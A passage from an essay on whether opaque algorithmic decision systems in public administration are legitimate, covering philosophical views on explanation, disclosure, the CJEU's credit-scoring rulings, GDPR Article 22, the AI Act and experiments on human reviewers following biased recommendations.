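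In another of Lazar's examples, a town decides to appoint 1,000 special constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up a crisp packet that you did not drop. She is one of the constables, but neither of you can prove it. He concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

The litter example supports only part of the requirement. The town's mistake was to keep no record of whom it had appointed, and a legislature can easily avoid that by passing a public law that authorises an opaque model by name. Everyone could then verify the model's authority without understanding any of its decisions. The case for the rest of the requirement depends on procedural legitimacy, because somebody has to learn how a benefits model works to know whether it treats like cases alike or relies on evidence it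 should not use.

Lazar argues that the state owes the explanation mainly to the political community, whereas most writers think first of the individual applicant. On this view, the state need not explain every decision to everyone, but it must be able to explain its decision systems well enough for a reasonable citizen to judge them. What such an explanation should contain is a separate problem. This standard is less demanding than Danaher's, and a finance ministry could meet it. Lazar also allows that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a sufficiently important goal can outweigh a lack of it.

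### Reasons as well as information

Some political theorists think that people need access to the specific reasons for decisions about them. Freedom of information helps citizens in their role as lawmakers, because it tells them what the government is doing, but they need these reasons in their role as people subject to the law. This view draws on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues that a just society must treat its members as equals in a way that they can see for themselves. An assurance from the authorities is not enough, because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and misjudge one another's interests.

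An agency gets its authority from the laws that elected representatives pass. Its decision carries out their will only if the result follows from applying the law to the facts of the case. The demand for an explanation is therefore a demand both that such a reason exists and that the person affected can obtain it.

A judge who convicts a guilty man on a coin toss wrongs him even though the verdict is correct. Police may fine a driver because they measured her speeding, but not because she owns a sports car and sports car owners often speed. A learned fraud score is more like evidence of car ownership than a speed measurement, since it measures how closely a claim resembles past fraudulent claims. On this view, disclosure alone would not solve the problem, because an agency could publish every number in its model without giving the claimant a reason for its decision.

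The contrast between statistics and individual facts is less sharp than the example suggests. An official who accepts a payslip also relies on the generalisation that payslips are usually genuine. But a payslip is evidence of the claimant's own income, which the law makes relevant, while her neighbours' record of fraud has no bearing on whether she qualifies. The demand is easier to defend if it requires a link between the decision and a fact that the law treats as relevant, however the agency established that fact.

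Not every step in a decision needs a reason. A police officer who matches a driver to the photograph on a licence cannot say how she did it, so using a camera for the same job does not deprive the driver of an explanation. The theorists who demand reasons for decisions also accept that opaque tools can be legitimate, provided that lawmakers introduce them openly and for stated reasons, and that the bodies that hear appeals do not use them.

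The newest argument against opacity concerns what people believe. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, writes that "opacity is a legitimacy defect", however accurate the system. If people cannot tell why a system acted, even its correct decisions look arbitrary to them, and they have no reason to believe that it governs them rightfully. Where explaining every output is infeasible, he says an agency can instead publish stable principles for the whole system, send a short letter of reasons when much is at stake, and offer a second look that produces a real answer.

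Abiri's claim is about perceived legitimacy, so surveys can test it. He cites a study in which Chinese respondents were more accepting of even online censorship when it took an orderly legal form. His argument gives governments a practical reason to explain their decisions, but it does not establish that an unexplained decision wrongs a person who is content with it.

### Human officials are opaque too

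Officials also make decisions for reasons they cannot fully state. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems, and suspect that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard. People often act on a hunch and supply the reasons afterwards. The argument is that if we accept such decisions from a clerk, we should accept them from a program that is no less transparent.

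Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found in three experiments that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, although judges, recruiters and doctors often explain very little. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers suspect that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. That mistaken belief would explain the double standard but would not justify it.

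Some philosophers defend holding algorithms to a higher standard than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue for this in two kinds of situations. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be just as opaque but says that their opacity is safer, because the hidden processes behind human choices evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so their failures are familiar. AI systems differ from one another, change fast and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Some of Hill's examples involve AI destroying humanity, which is far removed from the decisions of a benefits office, but he makes the same point about discrimination. People know roughly how a prejudiced official behaves, whereas a model may disadvantage a group, and conceal that it is doing so, in new ways.

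Officials also disagree. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials with different judgements and incentives arguing with one another, and that the framers of the US Constitution counted on this disagreement to resist concentrated power. The Australian lawyers who warned against income averaging disagreed in this way, although they failed to stop it. A harsh clerk affects only the people on her list, and a colleague may notice, but a flaw in a model affects everyone the model scores.

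Lazar gives the best answer to the double-standard objection, and it does not depend on human minds being clear or safe. A tribunal reviewing a clerk's decision wants to know which rule she applied, what evidence she had, whether she treated similar applicants in the same way and whether she had the power to decide. Her office can answer these questions from its files even if she does not understand her own motives. Algorithmic systems could often meet the same standard, so holding them to it is not a double standard. The objection does rule out demanding that software explain its inner workings more fully than any person could.

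### Do better results settle the matter?

The strongest argument for an opaque system is that it makes fewer mistakes. A clear explanation does little to help an applicant who loses her rent money because of a clerk's mistake. This argument appeals to output legitimacy, but it is also democratic, because administrative agencies exist largely to carry out the legislature's decisions. If parliament has voted to pay everyone who qualifies, an office that pays more of those people carries out that decision more faithfully.

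Some legal scholars go further and argue that algorithms could weaken populism, which sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Populists treat the will of the majority as the whole of democracy, an extreme appeal to input legitimacy, and they attack the parliaments and other bodies that check majorities. Algorithms could shift attention to results by showing what a policy would do. For instance, a model might estimate how many migrants would face torture if expelled under a proposed rule, and voters could weigh that estimate against the slogans used to promote it.

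These scholars make their argument on the condition that citizens understand the issues that the government gives to algorithms, parliament chooses those issues, and both can challenge the results. They also say that algorithms should not set society's goals. Under these conditions, their argument supports an open system that informs political choices, but not one that refuses people for reasons nobody can discover. The scholars may also be too hopeful about populists, who can dismiss a number from an opaque model as another invention of the elite.

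Lazar objects that good results aren't enough to make a decision legitimate, because a wise and kindly dictator might also produce them and citizens would still have a reason to overthrow him. The comparison with medicine looks harder to answer, since most patients would choose an effective drug that doctors can't explain over a less effective one that they can. But trials can measure whether a drug works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both usually want the same thing. A fraud score may have none of these advantages. There may be no reliable record of who cheated, and the agency may want to save money while the claimant wants to be paid.

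### Does opacity matter in itself?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that Danaher's argument is too simple, because opacity can make government illegitimate only by leading to something else, such as a breach of the public's rights or of the obligations that rulers owe them. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense. If so, the standards that philosophers developed for human rulers would apply to algorithms with less force, and anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate would need a new argument.

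Volkov's first claim is useful because it requires critics to name the right that an unexplained decision violates. Often they can, as the Dutch court did when it based its SyRI ruling on the right to private life. *The contractual vacuum* treats that judgment as proof that opacity can itself be a failure of legality, since citizens cannot contest what is hidden from them. But the judgment fits Volkov's claim equally well, because the secrecy was unlawful on the grounds that it infringed a right.

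The second claim has less force against the systems that governments use today. A program has no duties, but the minister who adopted it and the agency that runs it do, and they keep those duties whatever software they use. If claimants have a right to reasons, the officials who chose a system that cannot supply them have violated that right. Volkov's puzzle would become pressing only if algorithms governed without any officials who had duties to the public.

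### Two per cent against six

Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply for a housing allowance in one year. An opaque system would wrongly refuse 200 of them (2%) and tell them only the result. Human officials would wrongly refuse 600 (6%) but give each one a reason. The table shows what each view implies about the opaque system.

| View | Is the opaque system legitimate? | Premise that decides |
|---|---|---|
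| Output legitimacy alone | Yes, more so than the officials | Only results make power rightful |
| Danaher | It has better results and a serious procedural defect, so the choice is a trade-off | People must be able to take part in decisions and understand them |
| Lazar | Not as described, though the 400 people spared might outweigh the defect | Citizens must be able to tell whether power over them is rightful |
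| Demand for reasons | No, unless lawmakers openly justified it and appeals go to people who give reasons | A decision must link the law to the facts of the case |
| Abiri | Defective at any error rate, but published principles and real appeals could repair it | People accept power as rightful when they can follow the reasons for it |
| Zerilli and colleagues | Yes, if the officials' reasons are worth no more than silence | Software owes no more transparency than people do |
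| Volkov | Opacity alone does not settle it | Opacity matters only through the duties and rights it breaches |

The totals overstate the opaque system's advantage, because reasons help people correct mistakes. A woman who reads that the office refused her for earning too much can send in her payslips. If nobody can successfully appeal against the opaque system, all 200 of its errors stand. The officials would match that figure if two-thirds of the people they wrongly refused appealed and won, but that is a lot to expect, since many people never appeal. If 30% appealed and won, 420 errors would remain, more than twice as many as under the opaque system.

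It also matters whether the same 200 people are refused every year. If officials made their mistakes at random, an applicant's chance of a wrong refusal three years in a row would be 0.06 × 0.06 × 0.06, or about two in 10,000. Real officials share prejudices, so the true number would be higher. A model that never changes will refuse the same 200 people every year while their circumstances stay the same. It makes a third as many mistakes each year, but it could permanently shut a small group out of the allowance without telling them why. Someone who cares about equal treatment could reasonably prefer the officials for that reason alone.

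To measure the 2% error rate, somebody must take a sample of refusals, establish the facts of each case and decide it again correctly. The vendor has an interest in a low number, and the Australian department assured its Ombudsman that Robodebt was sound. So even a person who cares only about results needs an independent check on them, and most of what Lazar asks for at the level of the system follows from that need. The right to an individual reason rests instead on the idea that the state owes an explanation to the person it refuses, which no error rate can prove or disprove.

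The importance of explaining a decision depends on the stakes. If a wrong refusal delays a bus pass by a fortnight, a vague letter seems an acceptable trade for two-thirds fewer mistakes. The case for giving people a reason they can challenge is much stronger when a wrong refusal would make a family lose their home.

The agency may not have to choose between the two. It could let the system approve the 9,800 applications it gets right and pass the other 200 to officials, who would decide each one and write any refusal themselves. If they wrongly refused 6% of those, only 12 people would lose money they were due, and each would have a stated reason they could contest. The true number would probably be higher, because the cases a model gets wrong may also be hard for people, and officials may copy the system's refusal instead of deciding afresh.

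## What kind of explanation would let the public judge a system?

Under Lazar's publicity requirement, citizens must be able to find out whether power over them is rightful, but the requirement does not specify what an agency should tell them. The agency could tell a rejected applicant what would have changed the result, publish the workings of its model, or defend the whole system in public. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk compares these options by asking who gains power from each. A good explanation lets people do something they could not do before, but it can also give somebody else power over them.

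The table applies this comparison to the man whose unemployment benefit stopped because of a high fraud score.

| Explanation | What the agency would provide | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A letter stating that his payment would have continued if he had reported his change of address within 14 days | The claimant, who can act on it, and the system's operators, who influence what he does |
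| Technical transparency | The model's design, its training data and the weight of each input | Experts who can interpret the material |
| System-level justification | A minister's public defence of the scheme's aims, its mistakes and who bears them | Citizens acting together, if a forum can question the minister |

### Telling people what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the applicant's details that would have led to a different decision. A woman refused a residence permit might learn that she would have received it with more money in the bank or more days in the country each year. The agency can find such changes by varying the model's inputs and observing its output, without examining the model's internal workings or revealing a trade secret. The change should be small and within her power, because she could not act on an explanation that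 she would have qualified if she were younger.

Supporters argue that such explanations give people more control over their lives. Someone who depends on an opaque bureaucracy cannot plan ahead, because a refusal may come at any time and she will not know how to reverse it. Once she knows what to change, she can decide whether the change is worth the effort.

Pamuk accepts that the applicant gains this power but objects that the applicant learns neither the reasons for the decision nor how reliable the system is, and so has to take the advice on authority. Many different changes might have reversed the decision, and the software usually offers only one or a few. If the designers select the change they think best for her, they are being paternalistic. If they select the smallest change in the numbers, they may ignore how hard that change would be for her.

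Suppose, for example, that the state removes a child from their parents because of a high risk score, and the parents learn that the score would fall if they moved house. They would have little choice but to move, even if nobody could tell them how the new address affected the child's safety. Such an explanation also puts the responsibility on the parents and leaves the system unquestioned. When people comply, the model's predictions become more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

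The objection is strongest when the advice comes from a statistical pattern. If the advice restates a public rule, such as an income limit set by parliament, the applicant can look up the rule and campaign against it. Counterfactuals can also expose mistakes. A woman who learns that she would have qualified with €5,000 less income may realise that the agency counted her wages twice. Pamuk, who considers counterfactuals not particularly useful for accountability, undervalues this kind of correction. But correcting one file does not fix the system, as the Robodebt appeals showed.

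### Publishing how the model works

Technical transparency means disclosing a model's design, its data and the influence of each input. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires extensive documentation of this kind. When a model is too complex to read, experts can build a simpler one that imitates its results and use it to estimate how much each input contributed. For the stopped benefit payment, they might produce a chart showing that a recent change of address and a gap between jobs added most to the score.

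The simpler model only imitates the original, and the experts who build it decide which parts to copy closely, so they can obscure things as well as reveal them. Their results are also too technical for most people and don't give them enough help in judging the details. The chart, for example, does not show whether moving house is a fair reason to suspect someone of fraud.

The public therefore needs experts to explain these systems. Officials often do not understand them either, so they hire specialists, frequently from the company that built the tool. Pamuk argues that these specialists gain power over both officials and the public, although they are unelected and fit poorly into the usual chain of accountability. This is a reason to oversee the experts, but it does not justify keeping models secret.

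Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been unusually open about its Family Screening Tool. The tool uses records from courts, jails, homelessness services and other agencies to give a risk score to each child referred to the county's child-protection service. Staff combine the score with their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. The county published its methods and much of its data, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the staff at work.

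Experts who examined the tool disagree about whether it is fair. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and an evaluation commissioned by the county found no significant bias. Other researchers found that the scores had racial disparities and that staff had reduced these disparities by distrusting the scores. Another critic argued that the tool discriminates against the poor. A parent cannot settle this dispute by reading the documents. Pamuk objects that county officials never defended the choices behind the tool in a public forum that would reach the families most affected. One such choice is how many needless investigations to accept to find one child in danger.

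### Defending the whole system

A system-level justification is a public defence of a whole system's aims, errors and distribution of burdens. Pamuk lists five things that a government could justify:

1. why a particular person received a particular decision
2. the rule that produced it
3. why the system pursues the target it does
4. how, and how well, its designers trained it to do so
5. what it does to society, including who gains and who loses

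Counterfactuals explain individual decisions, technical transparency shows the rule, and a system-level justification focuses on the system's target, training and effects on society. For the fraud score, a minister would have to explain why the department looks for overpayments but not underpayments, how many honest claimants it will inconvenience to catch one cheat, and which groups bear most of the mistakes. A legislature can question the minister on all of this, and citizens who learn that the system treats them the same way can organise.

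Some legal scholars think a system need only comply with existing law on discrimination and fair procedure. Pamuk replies that a learned model creates new rules, because it gives some people advantages over others based on patterns that no legislature chose. Pamuk concludes that the government should defend the model as it would a new budget or a change to welfare benefits. On this account, the A-level algorithm broke no law and would have passed Lazar's procedural tests, but the public could still reject it as unfair.

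The justification also doesn't have to satisfy everyone. Binns has argued that decision systems should rest on values nobody could reasonably reject. Pamuk thinks this leaves too little room for politics, since people disagree about what fairness requires. A government may defend its fraud score on its own party's values, and the opposition may attack those values.

However, a minister's speech justifying the whole system will not help the man waiting for his money to correct his file. Such a justification can supplement the reasons given for an individual decision but cannot replace them.

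### What a legislator can learn without opening the model

Suppose a fraud score screens 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are cheating. It catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people flagged, 4,950 (about 85%) are innocent. Honest claimants outnumber cheats by 99 to one, so even a small percentage of honest claimants is a large number of people. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the score is right about 95% of the time, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right 99% of the time.

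A legislator can judge the scheme from these figures without knowing anything about the model. If the agency stops every flagged payment, it cuts off more than five honest people for each cheat, so a flag is a poor reason to stop somebody's income. But the score is a reasonable way to choose which files officials read. They would expect to find about 59 cheats in 5,850 files picked at random, compared with 900 in the 5,850 files the score flags.

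Choosing the threshold is also a political decision. Suppose a higher threshold would catch only 70% of the cheats but wrongly flag just 1% of honest claimants. The agency would miss another 200 cheats and wrongly flag 3,960 fewer honest people, so the lower threshold wrongly flags about 20 honest claimants for each additional cheat it catches. Elected representatives, rather than the statisticians who calculate that ratio, should decide whether it is acceptable.

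The totals do not show who the 4,950 wrongly flagged people are. If a fifth of the honest claimants belong to a minority group, the score could wrongly flag 15% of that group and 2.5% of the other honest claimants, and the overall rate would still be 5%. The minority would then account for 2,970 of the 4,950, and its honest members would be six times as likely to be flagged as other honest claimants.

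The totals also omit how much money the cheats took, how long an innocent person waits for payment and whether the scheme is lawful. They depend on knowing who really cheated. If inspectors have always concentrated on one district, undetected fraud elsewhere will count as honesty, and the error rates will be wrong in ways the table doesn't show.

### Fear of cheats and competitors

An agency could publish such a table without disclosing anything about the model's inner workings. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, base their case for disclosure on this fact. They treat the public as the principal and the people who design and run decision systems as its agents. If those agents built a system cheaply or carelessly, secrecy helps them hide it. They can hardly admit this, so they may justify the secrecy by saying that applicants would game the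 system or competitors would copy it.

Gaming means making yourself look more deserving than you are. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of this only under four conditions:

- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure.
- The disclosed information concerns something that people can change.
- Changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
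- The change improves their score without making them more deserving.

People can easily game a charity's hiring rule if it requires only ten hours of volunteering, but few would volunteer ten hours a week for five years without being committed to the work. A claimant who corrects a false record is not gaming the system. On this reasoning, a benefits agency might have grounds to conceal that the score rises when people register a new address, since a cheat could stop registering, but it would have no such grounds to conceal the influence of age, which claimants cannot change.

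Trade secrecy exists partly to reward investment. That reason does not apply when a government builds its own system, and it is weak when a contract for a custom-made system already covers the cost of development. It is stronger when a company sells a product to many customers. Even then, secrecy may protect a scoring system for much longer than the investment justifies. Competitors can usually work out how a product was made by taking it apart, but they cannot easily do this with a scoring system, because its decisions are scattered among thousands of people who each see only their own.

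American law gives vendors considerable protection from disclosure. According to the Knight Institute essay *Transparency's AI Problem*, the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency controls, which often excludes software it licenses, and a separate exemption protects trade secrets. One study cited in the essay found that nearly half of 157 federal uses of AI came from commercial vendors or partnerships with private enterprise. *Transparency's AI Problem* also argues that interest in explaining individual decisions has drawn attention away from what the public as a whole needs to know.

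Vendors sometimes add that nobody can explain their model. Interpretability researchers got better in 2026 at identifying what individual parts of large models do, but they still cannot routinely give a complete and reliable explanation of a particular decision. Cofone and Strandburg think the problem is overstated, because a vendor can disclose the system's objective, training data and errors even if the calculation remains obscure.

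### Using errors to decide what else to disclose

Cofone and Strandburg would require operators of important systems to publish an error profile: how often the system wrongly harms people and how often it wrongly benefits them, with separate figures for each major group. They would also have to publish how the system's decisions are distributed across those groups. These disclosures would not help anyone cheat or copy the product. If the pattern looked suspicious, the operator would have to justify it or, failing that, disclose more.

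A lopsided pattern of errors may have a good justification. Denying food aid to a family that needs it almost certainly does more harm than giving it to one that does not, so a good system would lean towards granting aid. The pattern is suspect when it suits the operator better than the public. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur. Between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Police departments would complain about missed crimes but had little reason to complain about false alarms, and the people the program wrongly drew attention to were not its customers.

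Patterns can also reflect the available data. Poor families appear in more of the records that child-protection software uses, so the software tends to make more false predictions of abuse about them. County officials should have to say in public whether the county should tolerate that or pay for a better system.

The proposal depends on measuring errors accurately. Operators rarely know the right answer in every case, so they would have to estimate error rates from old data or by reviewing a sample of cases thoroughly. If an operator produced no estimate, Cofone and Strandburg would count that against it and rely on the distribution of decisions across groups. They also hold that equal error profiles make it reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased, but that conclusion isn't justified if the records used to identify errors are themselves biased. As with the error rate in the housing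 allowance example, somebody independent should check the figures.

### Different information for different audiences

Disclosure does not have to mean publishing everything or nothing. Cofone and Strandburg would adjust the information to the audience and release more detail if earlier disclosures revealed problems. For the fraud score, that might work as follows:

- The public receives the error profile, the sources of the data and the system's objective.
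- Claimants also learn which facts about them counted, except those that a cheat could easily fake.
- An independent auditor or expert agency examines the code and the full model.
- A court can order the vendor to show its secrets to a claimant's lawyers and experts, who must keep them confidential.

This arrangement answers most objections about gaming and competition, but it depends on intermediaries, whom Pamuk distrusts. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge the danger and suggest paying attention to who funds the auditors and giving claimants' representatives a legal duty of loyalty. The risk is smaller if the public receives simple counts of people, because anyone can see that 4,950 is more than 900 without an auditor's help.

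### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

EU law already gives individuals a right to some explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had automatically rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the firm had to do.

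The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A counterfactual may be appropriate, but simply handing over an algorithm is not enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* notes that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. The explanation is meant to let her challenge the decision, which she cannot do with a page of formulas.

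A firm can no longer withhold information from a customer just by claiming that it is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that the CJEU ruled out this blanket exclusion and required each case to be assessed separately.

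Like Pamuk, the judges had doubts about raw technical disclosure, though they were more favourable to counterfactuals. Their treatment of trade secrets also resembles disclosure by audience, since a trusted body sees what the customer may not. But the right belongs to individuals asking about their own data, so the ruling does not require Dun & Bradstreet to tell the public how many reliable customers it rates as bad risks, or whether they belong disproportionately to one group.

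### Can a public justification be more than advocacy?

Governments are used to defending themselves. A minister who has to justify a fraud score may come up with reasons after the decision, choose the most flattering figures and talk about protecting honest taxpayers. Australian ministers defended Robodebt by citing a report from the Ombudsman, who had been misled. The researchers who designed the Allegheny tool promoted it as a way to increase accuracy and equity, goals that hardly anyone opposes, but according to Pamuk they did not publicly acknowledge the trade-offs they had made.

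Pamuk expects justifications to be partisan and treats them as only the first part of accountability as Bovens defines it, to be followed by questions and consequences. Without an attentive public and a working way to punish officials, a justification may achieve nothing. Justification also depends on a government being willing to explain itself, and the US government was not willing when it began using AI to help revoke foreign students' visas.

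The best protection against empty advocacy is to require claims that evidence could disprove. No evidence could disprove a minister's promise that a score will "support fairness". A testable promise would be that the score will stop the payments of no more than 1,000 honest claimants a year, for no more than ten days each. If the department makes that promise before the system starts and an outside body counts the results, the opposition can hold the minister to it. The minister could choose an easier target, such as 5,000, but would then have to explain to parliament why that number is acceptable.

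## Does a human reviewer keep decisions answerable?

Someone whose benefit has stopped wants a person to read their file, and a published error rate does not meet that need. Laws on automated decisions are often meant to provide this through human review, which means that a person must approve, check or be able to overturn the result.

Lawmakers have good reasons to like human review. An official can listen to the claimant and may notice something the software has no field for, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed appointment. A program cannot answer to a court or a parliament, so putting a person's name on the decision seems to provide someone who can. Human review is also politically convenient, because an agency can keep its software and still tell the public that people are in charge.

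The reviewer therefore has to catch errors and answer for the result, but she may do one without the other. She can still take the blame if she approves every decision, and she may find many errors without having any say over the system that keeps producing them.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An automatic refusal of an online credit application counts, and stopping a benefit payment surely does too. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

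An agency that wants to stop payments therefore needs either a law that permits full automation or an official who takes part in each decision. The second option is tempting because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk's click were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, an agency could remove the claimant's safeguards by adding a clerk who changes nothing. The clerk's involvement has to be meaningful, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, but a claimant cannot see what the clerk did before clicking.

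### When the score is the decision

The CJEU dealt with a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

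If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, she might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which binds organisations even if nobody complains. This was its first interpretation of the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

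The court considered what happens to people with bad scores, rather than who formally makes the decision. If officials stop nearly every payment that a vendor's software flags, the vendor's score is probably the decision, whoever signs the letter. But the court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive. Its reasoning also relied on two organisations being involved, so it applies less clearly when an agency scores claims itself and its own clerks approve the results. In either case, somebody must find out how often the people involved disagree with the software.

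The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of circumstances in which organisations may make automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In May 2026 a compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" to such decisions. Barczentewicz, a critic of European privacy regulators, concludes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the draft preserves the prohibition from the SCHUFA case. But the draft's explanatory notes would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the member governments agreed their negotiating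 position in October, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The existing Article 22 applies until the governments and Parliament agree on a law.

### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also puts the duty on developers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include software that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

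Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. However, a person can know about a bias and still have it, and Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch.

### Green's two objections

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind rest on a mistaken belief about what people can do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research suggested that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies require. They accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and telling them to use their discretion does not help them distinguish the two.

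He also objects that such rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. They give "a false sense of security", since an agency can answer any complaint about errors by saying that an official checks every case. The earlier example's fraud score was wrong about 85% of the people it flagged, so an agency would find it hard to defend using the score to stop payments automatically. Using it to advise a trained official would be much easier to defend, even if she followed the advice every time.

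When someone suffers harm, people tend to blame the official first. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such officials to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the impact to protect everything behind it. The official did not choose the vendor, set the threshold or decide how many files she must clear in a day, so a parliamentary committee that questions her will learn little beyond why she clicked. Bovens's problem of many hands makes this worse, because her name is on the letter and she is much easier to find than the manager who set the threshold.

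Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting a system, it would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both claims, so the people choosing the system would face scrutiny while they could still choose differently.

### What overseers did in experiments

Two recent experiments tested whether people correct a biased system. In one from the University of Washington, presented in October 2025, 528 people in the United States screened equally qualified applicants for 16 jobs, ranging from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. The researchers showed them simulated AI recommendations with varying degrees of racial bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices mirrored even moderate bias, and that they followed severely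 biased recommendations about 90% of the time. With no AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate, so the recommendations seem to have introduced the discrimination.

These participants were not working recruiters, and nobody's career depended on their choices. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair.

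The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, in 55% of cases for each, according to an earlier conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study. Using the fair system therefore did more to reduce bias than having a professional oversee the discriminatory one.

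A rate of 55% doesn't suggest blind obedience, because someone choosing between two applicants without reading the advice would agree with it about half the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024) first summarised the results by saying that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". These professionals disagreed with the software quite often, but no more often when it discriminated. They also tended to accept suggestions that matched their own leanings.

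### Deferring too much and overriding selectively

The Washington participants deferred too much to the system. The European professionals come closer to selective override, in which people reject the system's advice in some kinds of cases and accept it in others for reasons unrelated to whether the advice is right. Encouraging reviewers to trust their own judgement should reduce deference but may make selective override worse.

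In one version of the fraud score example, the score flagged 4,950 honest claimants, of whom 2,970 belonged to a minority group. Suppose officials review every flag and release payments to the claimants whose explanations they believe. They believe 40% of the honest claimants outside the minority, but only 10% of those in it.

| | Minority group | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 19,800 | 79,200 |
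| Wrongly flagged by the score | 2,970 (15%) | 1,980 (2.5%) |
| Released after review | 297 | 792 |
| Still without payment | 2,673 (13.5%) | 1,188 (1.5%) |

The officials have corrected 1,089 errors, and both groups are better off than they were without review. But under the score alone, an honest member of the minority was six times as likely as anyone else to lose a payment, and with review that has risen to nine times. The agency could truthfully report that its staff overturn more than a fifth of wrongful flags, and nobody would see this disparity until it published the figures for each group.

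Selective override can also do good. Staff in Allegheny County appear to have reduced racial disparities by overriding some of the risk scores. They had a telephone report and experience with similar families, so they knew things that the scores didn't reflect. Another team's overrides might not reduce disparities.

### Conditions under which review can work

Participants in the experiments judged a recommendation but, as far as the published summaries indicate, could not phone an applicant or ask for another document. Officials sometimes can, and Australian officers did so when they checked income mismatches before Robodebt. Green's evidence is strong against review as agencies usually set it up, but weaker against review in which officials can make such inquiries.

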